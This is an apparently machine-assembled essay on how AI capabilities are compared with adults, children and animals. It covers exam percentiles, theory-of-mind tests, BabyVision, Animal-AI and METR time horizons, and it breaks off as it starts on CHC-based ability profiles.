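A small sample gives an imprecise estimate of the human average. Suppose 20 people take a test and average 70%, with a standard deviation of 15 points. The margin of error on that average is about 2 × 15 / √20, or nearly 7 points either way, so a model that scores 74% may or may not be better than the average person in the population they came from. A larger sample shrinks the margin of error, but it doesn't correct the bias from testing whoever is convenient, such as colleagues or people who sign up online.

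*Toward best research practices in AI Psychology* (2023) asks researchers to specify which human population they mean, and warns that psychology relies too heavily on people from rich, educated, Western countries. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of dangerous knowledge in chemistry and biology, asks developers to state how many people took the human version of the test and how it differed from the model's.

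*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes a standard reference group, a demographically representative sample of adults who have at least finished upper secondary school. They would get the same instructions and tools as the AI. Using the same group would make percentiles from different tests easier to compare, and it seems a sensible default for everyday abilities. It would be a bad choice for the bar exam, where nearly any system trained on some legal text would outscore nearly everyone in the sample.

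### What exam results predict about work

For a prospective user, the most important objection is that even a flawless percentile may be a poor guide to professional work. AI Snake Oil's article argues that professional exams, especially the bar exam, overemphasise subject knowledge and underemphasise practical skills, which are much harder to test. Language models are especially good at recalling subject matter, so the exams overstate their professional ability. Narayanan and Kapoor add that any two bar exam questions are more like each other than either is like a lawyer's daily work.

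They suspected that models passed exams with fairly shallow reasoning, which is hard to say of systems that have since settled famous open problems in mathematics. But their point about the exams doesn't depend on how models reason, and GPT-4's results give it some support. Its essays, which are closer to a lawyer's daily work, ranked far lower than its multiple-choice answers.

Evidence from other professions is similar. Science News' *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky*, published in early 2025, describes a study in which GPT-4 seemed to beat doctors at diagnosis, and more detailed research in which comparable models did far worse than doctors under realistic conditions. A good result on a tidy test therefore poorly predicted performance under realistic conditions, though these models are too outdated to show how current ones compare with doctors.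 Reiter (2025), in *benchmarks distract us from what matters*, cites a review of AI in law by Kapoor and colleagues, which found that the most valuable legal capabilities are also the hardest to measure, so better exams may not solve this problem soon.

Still, exam results are informative. GPT-4 took more than 30 exams, and OpenAI reports that it did no specific training for them, so coaching for individual tests is an unlikely explanation for its scores. It is hard to do well across law, biology, history and statistics without learning a good deal about each. Models have also kept improving on questions that are not public. GPT-5.6's score on the offline IQ test equals one that o3 reached only on the public test. The knowledge that exams test is also useful in its own right, for example when someone asks a chatbot to explain a contract.

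David Rein, a researcher at METR, reasonably argues in Science News that benchmark results are weak evidence of real-world capabilities but can be informative for comparing models. The shift from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 is a good example. Martínez's corrections lower both models' percentiles, but the improvement from about the 2nd percentile of first-time candidates to the 62nd is just as impressive.

By 2026 even comparisons between models had become less dependable. *오픈AI 최신 AI 아스트라가 5위?* (서, 2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 61 on Artificial Analysis's combined benchmark index in September, the same as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Yet early reviews described large gains in programming, computer use and long tasks. Some of the praise came from interested parties, including OpenAI's president. But Epoch AI's trial, in which top-scoring models fell short of the standard for its staff, also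 suggests that high scores do not guarantee useful work.

Narayanan and Kapoor proposed in 2023 that researchers should study professionals using AI tools in their jobs, rather than compare a bot with a professional. In *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans*, Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026) also object to the field's focus on superhuman performance by AI working alone. A law firm would learn much more from studies of lawyers using AI than from a percentile, but these studies could not rank the model against the lawyer because they would measure the two together.

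## Comparisons with children and animals

Psychologists have measured what children can do at each age for more than a century, so a child's age looks like a firmer standard than a job title. In 1908 the French psychologists Alfred Binet and Théodore Simon sorted short test questions by the age at which most children could answer them. A six-year-old who could answer questions up to the eight-year-old level had what psychologists later called a mental age of eight. The first IQ scores were mental age divided by real age, multiplied by 100, which gives this child an IQ of 133.

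### Why age works for children

Binet's method works because children acquire abilities in a fairly stable order. Suppose there are ten abilities and every child acquires them in the same order. A child can then have only 11 possible sets of abilities: none, the first, the first two, and so on up to all ten. A parent who hears that the child has seven abilities knows exactly which seven. Without a fixed order, there are 1,024 possible sets, and 120 of them contain exactly seven abilities, so the parent learns much less from hearing the number.

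Children acquire mental abilities in an order that is only roughly fixed. In 2004 the psychologists Henry Wellman and David Liu gave preschoolers several tests of theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people know, want and believe. Most of the children fitted one sequence. They understood that two people can want different things before they understood that someone can believe something false. Later work in China found two of the early steps in the opposite order. Jean Piaget's stages are broader. *Core Knowledge Deficits in Multi-Modal Language Models* (2024) puts the start of his "concrete operational" stage at about seven, when children grasp, for example, that pouring water into a taller glass doesn't change the amount, and the start of formal reasoning at about 11 or 12.

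A child's age also lets people infer abilities that nobody tested. A babysitter who hears that a child is eight will assume the child can recognise a face and find the bathroom.

### AI systems learn in a different order

Children learn to read a clock years before any could enter a mathematics olympiad. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* notes that a version of Google's Gemini scored at gold-medal level in the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, while the top model on a test of reading analogue clocks got 50.1% right, compared with 90.1% for people.

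Even within a single ability, AI systems can master skills in a different order from children. *CogToM* (2026) gave language models theory-of-mind tests arranged by the age at which children pass them. Many models were close to human level on the emotional reasoning that children master late, but failed the most basic tests of what somebody likes. *CogToM* calls this "developmental inversion".

The likely reason is that children and models start from different material. A baby sees and grasps objects for a year or so before saying much, whereas a language model starts with text, most of it written by adults. But training a model on the sort of language a child hears does not seem to be enough to reproduce the order in which children learn. *Specialization, Diversity, and Scaling in Child-Scale Language Models* (2026) tested whether the order in which small models learned words helped to predict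 when children learn them. Adding the models' order did not improve predictions that already used how common and how concrete each word was.

Some evidence does support a developmental comparison. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (2025) describes research finding that the developing brain represents speech sounds before whole words and concepts, and that language models progress similarly during training. Any learner may have to learn some parts of language before others. That would support a developmental scale for language processing, but not one that could predict whether a model can read a clock.

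### The theory-of-mind tests

The best-known attempt to give a language model an age used false-belief tests. In one type, a bag of popcorn is labelled "chocolate". Sam, who can't see inside, reads the label. A child who understands false beliefs will predict that Sam expects chocolate. In the other type, John puts a cat in a basket and leaves, and Mark then moves the cat to a box. The child has to predict that John will look in the basket.

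In *Theory of Mind May Have Spontaneously Emerged in Large Language Models*, Kosinski (2023) reported that davinci-003, a version of GPT-3.5, solved 90% of 40 theory-of-mind tasks, matching the level of seven-year-olds. GPT-4 solved 95%. A research assistant had written new stories for the study, so the models could not simply have memorised them.

In *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, Ullman (2023) took one story of each type and made eight small changes. In one, the bag was transparent, so Sam could see the popcorn. The model still gave a 95% probability that she believed it held chocolate. When Sam couldn't read, the probability was 98%. Even when Sam had filled the bag and written the misleading label herself, it was 87%.

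Ullman thinks such failures should count for more than a high average. Suppose a machine correctly answers a hundred easy multiplications, such as 5 × 5, but fails on 213 × 261. Its average is about 99%, yet it has probably memorised answers instead of learning to multiply.

Kosinski replied that eight failures, all from two of his 40 tasks, couldn't show how often the model would fail in general. He also suggested that a model might fail the transparent-bag task because it didn't understand transparency. The first reply is fair, but the second doesn't explain why the model predicted that Sam would be fooled by her own label.

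Kosinski also improved the test, which did more to settle the matter. In the revised paper, *Evaluating Large Language Models in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2023), each false-belief story has three controls in which the character knows the truth, for example because she has looked in the bag. Each of the four stories also has a version with the popcorn and chocolate swapped, and a model must answer two prompts about every version. It solves the task only if it gets all 16 answers right. After Kosinski revised the stories, davinci-003's score fell from 90% to 60%, and after he added the controls it fell to 20%, below the average for three-year-olds. GPT-4's score fell only to 75%, which he matched to the performance of six-year-olds.

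According to Ullman, the earliest version of Kosinski's paper put the best model at about the level of nine-year-olds. So the age assigned to davinci-003 fell from nine to seven to under three within a year, though the model stayed the same.

Even the final ages are doubtful. The children's averages come from an analysis of 178 earlier studies, and Kosinski acknowledges that his scoring is stricter than usual for people. A model must get all 16 answers right to solve a task, and nobody knows how many six-year-olds would do that. If errors are independent, a model that gets each answer right with probability *p* solves a task with probability *p*¹⁶. A model that is right 90% of the time would then solve only 19% of the tasks, and one that is right 98% of the time would solve 72%. Real errors tend to cluster, so these figures are only a rough guide, but a model "below the level of three-year-olds"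 may have answered most of the individual questions correctly.

In *Clever Hans or Neural Theory of Mind?* (2023), Shapira, Levy and colleagues tested 15 models on six tasks and added variations like Ullman's to Kosinski's stories. The models did worse on the variations, which the researchers took as evidence that the models relied on shallow shortcuts. One task was to recognise a faux pas, such as a guest telling the hosts about a dislike of apple pie without knowing that the hosts have baked one. The best model did worse on this task than if it had always given the most common answer.

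But a poor score can mislead as much as a good one. *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* compared models with 1,907 people. GPT-4 did at least as well as people on false beliefs, indirect requests and misdirection, but struggled with faux pas. Follow-up tests suggested that it could make the right inference but was too cautious to commit to it. Meta's LLaMA2 outscored people on faux pas, apparently because it tended to assume that characters were ignorant whatever the story.

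Newer models can also act on what others believe. *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (2026) asked models to plan actions that would lead other agents to hold particular beliefs, without persuading them through conversation. GPT-5 completed about 80% of the tasks, more than the human participants did, though changes in context affected its performance more than theirs. For some models, but not GPT-5, failing a simple question about beliefs predicted failure on the matching, apparently harder planning task.

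On this evidence, models are now at least as good as ordinary adults at many written theory-of-mind tasks, but this doesn't show whether they solve them as people do. Researchers who study animals have long faced the same question, and Pang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Do large language models have a theory of mind?*, suggest borrowing their methods. An ape that seems to read a rival's mind may only have learned to associate certain postures with food, so researchers vary the test to rule out simpler explanations one by one. Ullman varied a test in the same way when he gave davinci-003 the transparent-bag version.

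### Giving children and machines the same test

Kosinski took his child scores from other people's experiments. A fairer comparison gives the same test to both.

In *BabyVision*, Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026) compared AI models with children on visual puzzles that need little language, such as following a line through a tangle or finding two identical shapes. They gave 20 questions to 80 children, 20 each at ages 3, 6, 10 and 12. Most of the models scored well below the average three-year-old. Google's Gemini 3 Pro was the only one consistently above that level, but it was about 20 points behind the six-year-olds.

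On a 20-question test, 20 percentage points is four questions, and the children came from a single school population, so we shouldn't rely much on the exact ages. The full test of 388 questions gives a more precise comparison, though only with adults. Sixteen adults with university degrees averaged 94.1%, while Gemini 3 Pro got 49.7%. The gap was widest in counting the blocks in a drawing of a three-dimensional stack, where the adults got every question right and the best model got 20.5%.

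Much of this gap closed within months. Qwen, Alibaba's AI team, reported in August 2026 that its small model Qwen3.8-27B scored 65.7% on BabyVision, up from 28.9% for Qwen3.6-27B. The newer model scored 85.6% with a tool that the results table calls "CI", presumably a code interpreter. Qwen gives no results for the children's 20 questions, so these scores can't be matched to an age.

The same results show how little a model's success on hard questions reveals about its success on easy ones:

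| Model | Graduate science (GPQA Diamond) | Visual puzzles (BabyVision, without "CI") |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 91.3% | 12.6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 89.2% | 65.7% |

The two models score about two points apart in graduate science and 53 points apart on puzzles modelled on children's textbooks. No child has a profile like Opus 4.6's, and one could defend calling Opus 4.6 either "PhD-level" or "below a three-year-old".

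In a 2023 study, the developmental psychologist Alison Gopnik, with Eunice Yiu and Eliza Kosoy, asked children, adults and language models to choose an object for a job when the usual tool was missing. For example, someone without a compass could draw a circle by tracing the bottom of a round teapot, although a ruler seems more closely related to a compass. The children, aged three to seven, chose the useful object more often than the models did. Gopnik argues that language models are very good at passing on what people already know, but that discovering something new requires trying things out in the world. The recent mathematical discoveries are a serious problem for the general version of this claim, though mathematics is unusual because people can discover a great deal without physical experiments.

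*KiVA* (2024), another study from Gopnik's group, used visual analogies with toys and household objects. A participant sees an object change in colour, size, number or orientation, and must then apply the same change to a different object. Children aged three to five did much better than models such as GPT-4V and o1. The models could often identify what had changed, but had more trouble working out how it had changed and applying the rule to a new object. These models are now old, and BabyVision shows how fast visual scores can rise.

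*BabyVLM-V2* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) adapted ten tasks from a test kit for babies and toddlers. A small model that the researchers trained from scratch beat GPT-4o on some of the tasks, although GPT-4o has far broader knowledge.

### Animal-AI

Puzzles on paper don't test most of what young children and animals do, which is move around and get what they want. *The Animal-AI Environment* (2023) describes a simulated three-dimensional arena where an AI agent, in place of a laboratory animal, looks for rewards that may be behind a wall, inside a tunnel or out of reach without a tool. According to *A little less conversation, a little more action, please* (2024), the full set has 300 tests with three variants each. In a 2019 competition, more than 60 entrants submitted agents before seeing the tests.

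In 2022, Konstantinos Voudouris and colleagues compared 30 of these agents with 52 children aged six to ten. The agents did about as well as the children on simple navigation. The agents did significantly worse when they had to take a detour or remember that an object still existed after it went out of sight. Both groups did badly at using tools. A single overall score would have put the children ahead and hidden the similar results on simple navigation.

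Those agents had learned by trial and error in simulation. *A little less conversation* later put language models in control of the agent, without extra training. The models could complete some of the tasks, but the children still did better.

Comparing the agents with actual animals is harder. A crow can't easily take the simulated test, and its performance in a real laboratory also depends on hunger, fear and physical ability. The tests were also easier than what animals face. *The Animal-AI Environment* (2019), the paper that introduced the arena, mentions many tasks some animals can solve that the arena's designers left out as too complex for the AI of the time.

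### Cats, dogs and the ladder of nature

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, said in 2023 that AI was not yet as intelligent as a dog, and he later made the same comparison with a house cat. He based the comparison on a cat's ability to understand how objects around it behave, remember what has happened to it, and plan a series of movements, such as a route from the floor to the top of a cupboard. LeCun argued that language models lacked this understanding of the physical world because they had learned mainly from text. Even a nine-month-old baby, he said, is surprised to see an object float in mid-air.

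The Animal-AI results supported him on physical tasks, at least for models from 2024. His point about planning holds up less well as a general claim, since OpenAI's agents now finish research tasks that would take a person hours. Because a cat can't do that research and a language model can't catch a mouse, whether the model is "dumber than a cat" depends on how much weight someone gives each ability.

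Comparing AI systems to animals sounds more meaningful than it is because people are used to picturing animals on a ladder. Aristotle ranked living things from plants up to humans, and medieval scholars extended the ranking to angels. For much of the twentieth century, psychologists who studied animals compared fish, rats, cats and monkeys as if each were a step toward the next. People still use the same picture in debates about AI, where they draw a line from a mouse to Einstein.

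In a 1969 paper, *Scala Naturae: Why There Is No Theory in Comparative Psychology*, William Hodos and C. B. G. Campbell argued that lining up living species doesn't reveal how intelligence developed. They pointed out that evolution forms a branching tree and that living species are not one another's ancestors. Monkeys did not descend from cats, or cats from rats. All three have been evolving since their last common ancestor, each adapting to its own way of life. Hodos and Campbell still wanted psychologists to compare species, but along real lines of descent or between animals that had adapted to similar problems.

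Different ways of life also produce different abilities. Clark's nutcracker, a bird of the American mountains, buries seeds in thousands of places and finds many of them months later. Most people would do badly at this, but few people would conclude that the bird is more intelligent than a person.

The best evidence for something like a single scale comes from general factors in animals. Judith Burkart, Michèle Schubiger and Carel van Schaik reviewed this research in *The Evolution of General Intelligence* (2017) and found it consistent with general intelligence in rodents and primates. They wanted more checks that the statistical factor reflected general intelligence, especially in primates. In one experiment with mice, a single factor explained 38% of the variation across five learning tasks, so a mouse that learned one task quickly tended to learn the others quickly too.

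A general factor in mice makes it reasonable to call one mouse cleverer than another. It doesn't help to rank a mouse against a pigeon, for the same reason that the general factor in people can't rank a person against a machine. There is also some evidence for ranking closely related species, since great apes tend to do better than other primates on a wide range of tasks. But apes and monkeys have similar senses, hands and brains. A language model has much less in common with either, so this evidence gives little reason to expect a model to fit on the same scale.

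Comparisons with children and animals are much more useful when they name one ability and use the same test for both sides. If a model is described as "worse than six-year-olds at following a line through a tangle", a developer knows what to fix and a user knows not to rely on it to read a wiring diagram. The comparison is also easy to repeat when the next model comes out. Describing the same model as "as clever as a six-year-old" would wrongly suggest that it can tell the time and that it can't do algebra.

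## Human task-completion time as a common unit

A test of a single ability, such as tracing lines, can fairly compare a model with a six-year-old, but it gives no way to weigh that result against skill at fixing software or looking up a fact. METR measures very different tasks in one unit, the time a skilled person needs to do them, so any job that takes an expert an hour is a one-hour task. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured in this unit, that it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%.

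The best public models had time horizons of up to 27 hours by November 2026, according to *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). In March 2025, the longest was about an hour. The new figure does not mean that a model could replace a person for more than three working days.

### How METR calculates a time horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) set out the method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, using 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. One three-second task is to pick out a particular kind of file from four file names. A nine-minute task is to fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation, and an eight-hour task is to make a program for testing trading strategies run much faster.

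The calculation then goes as follows:

1. Skilled people attempt each task against the clock. The length of the task is the geometric mean of the successful times. If one person needs one hour and another needs four, that is √(1 × 4) = 2 hours.
2. An AI model, with software that lets it use tools, attempts each task about eight times. Every attempt counts as a success or a failure, judged by a standard set at human performance.
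3. The researchers fit an S-shaped logistic curve that relates the model's chance of success to the logarithm of the human time.
4. They read off the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

The formula for the curve is

p = σ(β × (log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

Here p is the chance of success, t is the time a human takes to do the task, h is the model's 50% horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the bracket is zero, so p is one half.

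Suppose a model has a horizon of two hours and a β of 0.6, with logarithms to base 2, so that each doubling of the task's length lowers the bracket by 1. The curve gives these chances:

| Human time for the task | Model's chance of success |
|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 86% |
| 30 minutes | 77% |
| 1 hour | 65% |
| 2 hours | 50% |
| 4 hours | 35% |
| 8 hours | 23% |

Two hours is not a sharp cutoff. The model fails one in seven 15-minute tasks and completes nearly a quarter of eight-hour tasks.

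The 80% horizon comes from the same curve. σ(x) reaches 0.8 when x is about 1.39, so the task must be 1.39 / 0.6 = 2.3 doublings shorter than two hours, which is about 24 minutes. That fivefold drop is typical, since Kwa and colleagues found that models' 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons.

The choice of success rate can also change which model ranks first. A second model with a 50% horizon of only 90 minutes but a steeper curve, with a β of 1.2, would have an 80% horizon of 40 minutes. It would therefore rank above the first model at 80%, despite ranking below it at 50%. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports a similar case, in which Opus 4.5 set a record 50% horizon of 4 hours and 49 minutes but had an 80% horizon of just 27 minutes, about the same as that of older models.

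Someone who wants to delegate work without checking it would care more about a 99% horizon. METR's results and FAQ page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, explains why METR doesn't publish one. Measuring it would take many more tasks, all very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

### From two seconds to 27 hours

The unit's main advantage is that it can compare models with very different abilities. GPT-2 (2019) had a horizon of two seconds, and OpenAI's o3 (2025) had one of 110 minutes. An ordinary benchmark can't compare these two, because a test that GPT-2 could partly pass would be trivial for o3. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) describes human time as a "common currency" for very different kinds of task. People outside the field can also picture a two-hour job much more easily than a score on GPQA Diamond.

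Within METR's tasks, the logarithm of human completion time accounted for about 80% of the variation in models' average success rates. This was not obvious in advance, because some tasks that take people a long time, such as long multiplication, are easy for machines. For software at least, human time predicts which tasks will be difficult for models far better than a child's age does for theory of mind.

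Kwa and colleagues found that the longest horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Kinniment and colleagues now put the doubling time at about 3.6 months. An increase from one hour to 27 hours over 20 months is 4.75 doublings, or one every 4.2 months, but the comparison is rough because the two horizons come from different sets of tasks.

METR had to change its tasks because models had become too capable for the old set to measure well. In January, METR (2026) enlarged the set from 170 tasks to 228 and raised the number that take a person eight hours or more from 14 to 31. By May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable even with the larger set. The 27-hour figure comes from a newer, harder set with checkable answers.

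### How precise the number is

Estimates of long time horizons are much less certain than they look on a chart. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) reports that METR measured Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours in early 2026, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, explains that the interval was wide because there were few very long tasks, researchers had often guessed the human times for them, and the model was close to the top of what the tasks could measure.

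*How to game the METR plot* points out that the leading models of 2025 had horizons between one and four hours, and that only 14 of METR's tasks fell in that range. A developer could have raised its model's measured horizon considerably by improving the model on a handful of those tasks.

The estimates also depend on how the data are analysed. In March, METR (2026) reported that correcting a curve-fitting mistake cut the horizons of recent models by up to 20%. A bigger problem is that equal steps on the scale may not be equal steps in ability. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recalculated the horizons of 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. They found that tasks of between two and 30 minutes were nearly all equally hard for AI. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one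 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Outside that range, difficulty rises almost linearly with the logarithm of human time, so the doublings of the past year are probably more comparable with one another than the earlier ones were.

METR concedes much of this. In January, METR (2026) published a list of limitations by one of the original paper's main authors, who thinks many people overstate the precision of the measurements and draw conclusions the evidence doesn't fully support. He still believes the core results. The original paper presents the trend as more certain than any one model's horizon, because a set of tasks that happens to be too easy raises every model's horizon together.

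An outside check supports that distinction. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, tested how errors in the human times would affect the results. A systematic error as large as the typical spread between people would multiply or divide every horizon by 2.3, but every variation of the analysis changed the doubling time by less than 10%. If the same error affected the new tasks, the 27-hour horizon could be anywhere from about 12 to 62 hours. This would have little effect on a ranking of models, since all their horizons would shift together, but it would matter a great deal for comparing a model with a person.

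### Whose hours

METR timed professionals in software, machine learning or cybersecurity who had about five years' experience on average. Most had attended one of the world's top 100 universities. METR generally gave them only the instructions it gave the AI, so they lacked the knowledge most professionals have of their own code, their colleagues and past problems. METR therefore suggests thinking of a two-hour task as one that a new hire or freelance contractor could finish in two hours.

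Task-completion time depends heavily on who does the task. Kwa and colleagues timed people fixing real problems in METR's own software, and contractors took 5 to 18 times longer than the staff who maintained it. At those ratios, a task that takes a contractor 27 hours would take a maintainer about 1.5 to 5.5 hours. The AI agents did about as well as the contractors' times would predict.

People's times also depend on their tools. *WeirdML Time Horizons*, which applies the method to a different set of machine learning tasks, notes that METR let people use AI assistants on its eight-hour research tasks. When people finish a task faster, it counts as shorter, which lowers the horizon of any model that completes it. This effect will matter more as fewer professionals work without AI. If METR times people who use the latest assistants, a better assistant will complete more tasks but also make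 the tasks count as shorter.

Transformer's *Against the METR graph* objects that the tasks are contrived and that METR timed a small and biased sample of people. The sample is thin for some tasks. The original study had more than 800 timed attempts, but it used researchers' estimates for 21 tasks that nobody had been timed on. A constant bias would not change the growth rate, as in ErnestScribbler's check, but a bias that varied between tasks might. For example, if METR gave the hardest tasks to its strongest people, its times for those tasks would be too short, and the doubling time could be wrong. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data to test this.

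On the longer tasks, only 286 of 558 human attempts (51%) succeeded, and METR used the times of those successful attempts. ErnestScribbler found that accounting for the failures raises models' horizons by 28–47%, because the tasks are harder for people than the successful times suggest.

A 50% success rate is better than it sounds, because skilled people did about as well on these tasks overall, although some of them may have given up or run out of time. METR uses people to define the unit but does not assign them a horizon, so the axis has no point marked "human level". Kwa and colleagues note that a future AGI could technically have an infinite horizon if its success rate never fell to 50%, however long the task was.

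Comparing people and models directly on the same tasks avoids this difficulty. Kinniment and colleagues report that models now usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested on coding and optimisation tasks. This is a stronger claim about how models compare with people than the 27-hour figure, and it doesn't require converting performance into time.

### Horizons in other domains

A model's horizon depends on the kind of work, so METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method beyond software. In a preliminary version of the analysis, horizons for science questions, competition mathematics and understanding video were roughly similar to the one for software, which was then about an hour and a half. The horizon for operating a computer through its screen with a mouse was about 100 times shorter, or around a minute.

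Epoch AI's figures from the same period fit this. On a benchmark of simple computer tasks, people typically took 112 seconds and succeeded about 73% of the time, while the best AI systems succeeded a little over 40% of the time. Yet models could quickly find information in texts that would take most people days to read. These scores are old, but METR found horizons growing exponentially in other domains too, so a large gap between domains can persist even while models improve in all of them.

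METR expects time horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks. GPT-6 Astra got the flag question wrong, though it takes a person only a few seconds, so a horizon of many hours in software does not guarantee success on very short tasks elsewhere.

The common unit therefore makes a jagged profile easier to describe but doesn't remove the jaggedness. Someone who wants a single time horizon for a model has to decide how many tasks of each kind to include, which is the problem of weights again. METR chose mostly software and research tasks because it wanted to know whether AI could help build better AI. That mix is sensible for its purpose, but a hospital would need a very different one.

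### Whether long tasks are just longer

People could inflate a time horizon by stringing short tasks together. METR rules this out by requiring each task to be a coherent piece of work that is hard to split up. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems count as separate one-hour tasks because a thousand people could solve them at once. Debugging a complicated system can be a long task because each repair reveals a problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier ones.

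Even so, a long task might be hard only because it offers more chances to fail. Suppose a model has the same chance of making a fatal mistake in each minute's worth of human work. Its success rate on tasks that take a human time t would then be p = 2^(−t/h), where h is its 50% horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. The success rate would halve each time t increased by h, so a model with a two-hour horizon would complete 25% of four-hour tasks and about 6% of eight-hour ones. Its 80% horizon would be about a third of its 50% horizon.

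The measured gap between the 50% and 80% horizons is wider than a steady rate of mistakes predicts. The 80% horizon is usually a quarter to a sixth of the 50% horizon, and for Opus 4.5 it was less than a tenth. Models must therefore fail more short tasks than that rate predicts, which suggests that some tasks are hard for them for reasons unrelated to length. METR's results for GPT-5 also support this. Its 50% horizon was about 2 hours and 17 minutes, but on tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours it always succeeded at around a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. A user with a particular two-hour task would learn more from trying it a few times than from the 50% horizon.

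Long tasks also tend to require different skills from short ones. The three-second task needs one piece of knowledge, while the eight-hour one needs a plan and the ability to recover when the plan fails. Kwa and colleagues found that GPT-4 kept repeating an action that didn't work in 12 of the 31 failed attempts they examined. The later model o1 did this in only 2 of its 32 failures, but it gave up too early in half of the 32. Human time combines knowledge, planning and persistence into one number, whereas rating a task's demand level for each ability would measure them separately.

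The difference in kind may grow for the longest tasks. Kwa and colleagues chose one month of work, or 167 hours, as a milestone partly because new employees start to be useful after about that long. An AI that could complete month-long tasks might be able to learn how an organisation works, as a new employee does, and so overcome a newcomer's disadvantage. Forecasters often extend METR's trend towards the one-month milestone.

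### Work that nobody can check automatically

The original study used only tasks that a computer could score, so it left out most of what fills a working day. To see how much this mattered, Kwa and colleagues rated their longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as whether the situation changes during the work or whether resources are limited. Models did worse on messier tasks than on tidy ones of the same length, but they improved at a similar rate on both. METR uses this finding as its main reply to critics who say the trend is an artefact of tidy tests.

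The reply is valid but limited, because even the messiest of those tasks had an answer that a computer could check. METR later found that agents did substantially worse when it judged their work as a whole instead of by automatic tests. For example, code can pass every test and still be too badly documented for a colleague to accept.

The November update also included tasks that require judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, describes two of them. In one, models designed new tests for AI, and METR's staff found none of them useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Kinniment and colleagues report that models are improving on hard-to-score tasks too. Such tasks are difficult to give a time horizon because the method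 needs a clear line between success and failure, and two good judges may disagree about where to draw it.

### A 27-hour horizon in an ordinary job

METR's unit describes how hard a task is, so a 27-hour horizon doesn't mean that a model can work alone for 27 hours. Agents are typically several times faster than people at the tasks they can do. The horizon also doesn't mean that a model could take over 27 hours of an employee's work, since employees spend much of that time on meetings, unclear requests and problems that require knowing a project's history.

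Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that AI companies' own records show far shorter time horizons in real work. At an 80% success rate, Naam finds the frontier horizon of 26.7 hours to be 133 times longer than the horizon inside OpenAI and 177 times longer than the one inside Google. Those ratios imply real-world horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google.

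But the 26.7 hours comes from converting models' scores on Epoch AI's index into horizons, not from a METR measurement. METR's 27 hours is for a 50% success rate, and at the usual ratio between the 50% and 80% horizons, the 80% horizon would be only about five hours. That still leaves a more than twentyfold gap between METR's tasks and OpenAI's.

OpenAI's success rates for October were 46% on research tasks estimated to take two to four hours and 35% on those estimated to take four to eight. As a rough check, a logistic curve through the middle of those two ranges gives an 80% horizon of about 16 minutes, close to Naam's 12, and a 50% horizon of about 2.2 hours, less than a tenth of METR's 27.

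Some of that difference is presumably due to messier work and vaguer instructions, but some may arise because the two organisations count different people's hours. If OpenAI's estimates are for researchers who already know the project, and newcomers take 5 to 18 times longer, then 2.2 hours for an insider would be between 11 and 40 hours for one of METR's contractors. METR's figure falls inside that range. The ratio comes from a few tasks in one organisation's software, so this only suggests that the two results need not conflict. A manager deciding what to delegate should still plan with the 2.2-hour figure.

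## Ability profiles drawn from human psychology

An ability profile scores each of several abilities separately, without combining the scores, so it can show a manager which abilities a model lacks. A time horizon can't show this. Two groups have taken their lists of abilities from research on human minds. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, published one with 32 co-authors in October 2025, and Google DeepMind published another in March 2026.

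### Where the CHC hierarchy comes from

Hendrycks's group started from Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory, the hierarchy with the general factor, g, at the top, broad abilities below it and narrow abilities below those. The psychologists Raymond Cattell, John Horn, John Carroll and others built the hierarchy using factor analysis, a statistical method for finding groups of tests on which people's scores rise and fall together.

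Suppose a thousand people take four tests: vocabulary, general knowledge, mentally rotating shapes and mentally folding paper. The first two tests correlate at 0.7 and the last two at 0.6, but a test from one pair correlates with a test from the other at only 0.3. A psychologist would infer two broad abilities, one for acquired knowledge and one for visual processing. The weaker correlation between the pairs means that people who do well on one kind of test also tend to do well on the other, and the general factor, g, summarises this tendency.

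Narrow abilities are specific skills within a broad ability. For example, induction, the ability to work out the rule behind a pattern, is part of the broad ability to reason about new problems. Spatial scanning, which people use to find a way through a maze, is part of visual processing.

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) calls CHC theory the most empirically validated model of human intelligence. It notes that by the 2000s almost all the major intelligence tests that clinicians give to individuals followed the theory, at least implicitly. Its co-author Kevin McGrew helped develop the theory, so this assessment is not independent. Some psychologists dispute parts of the theory, but no rival list of human abilities has been tested nearly as much.

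### How a model earns points

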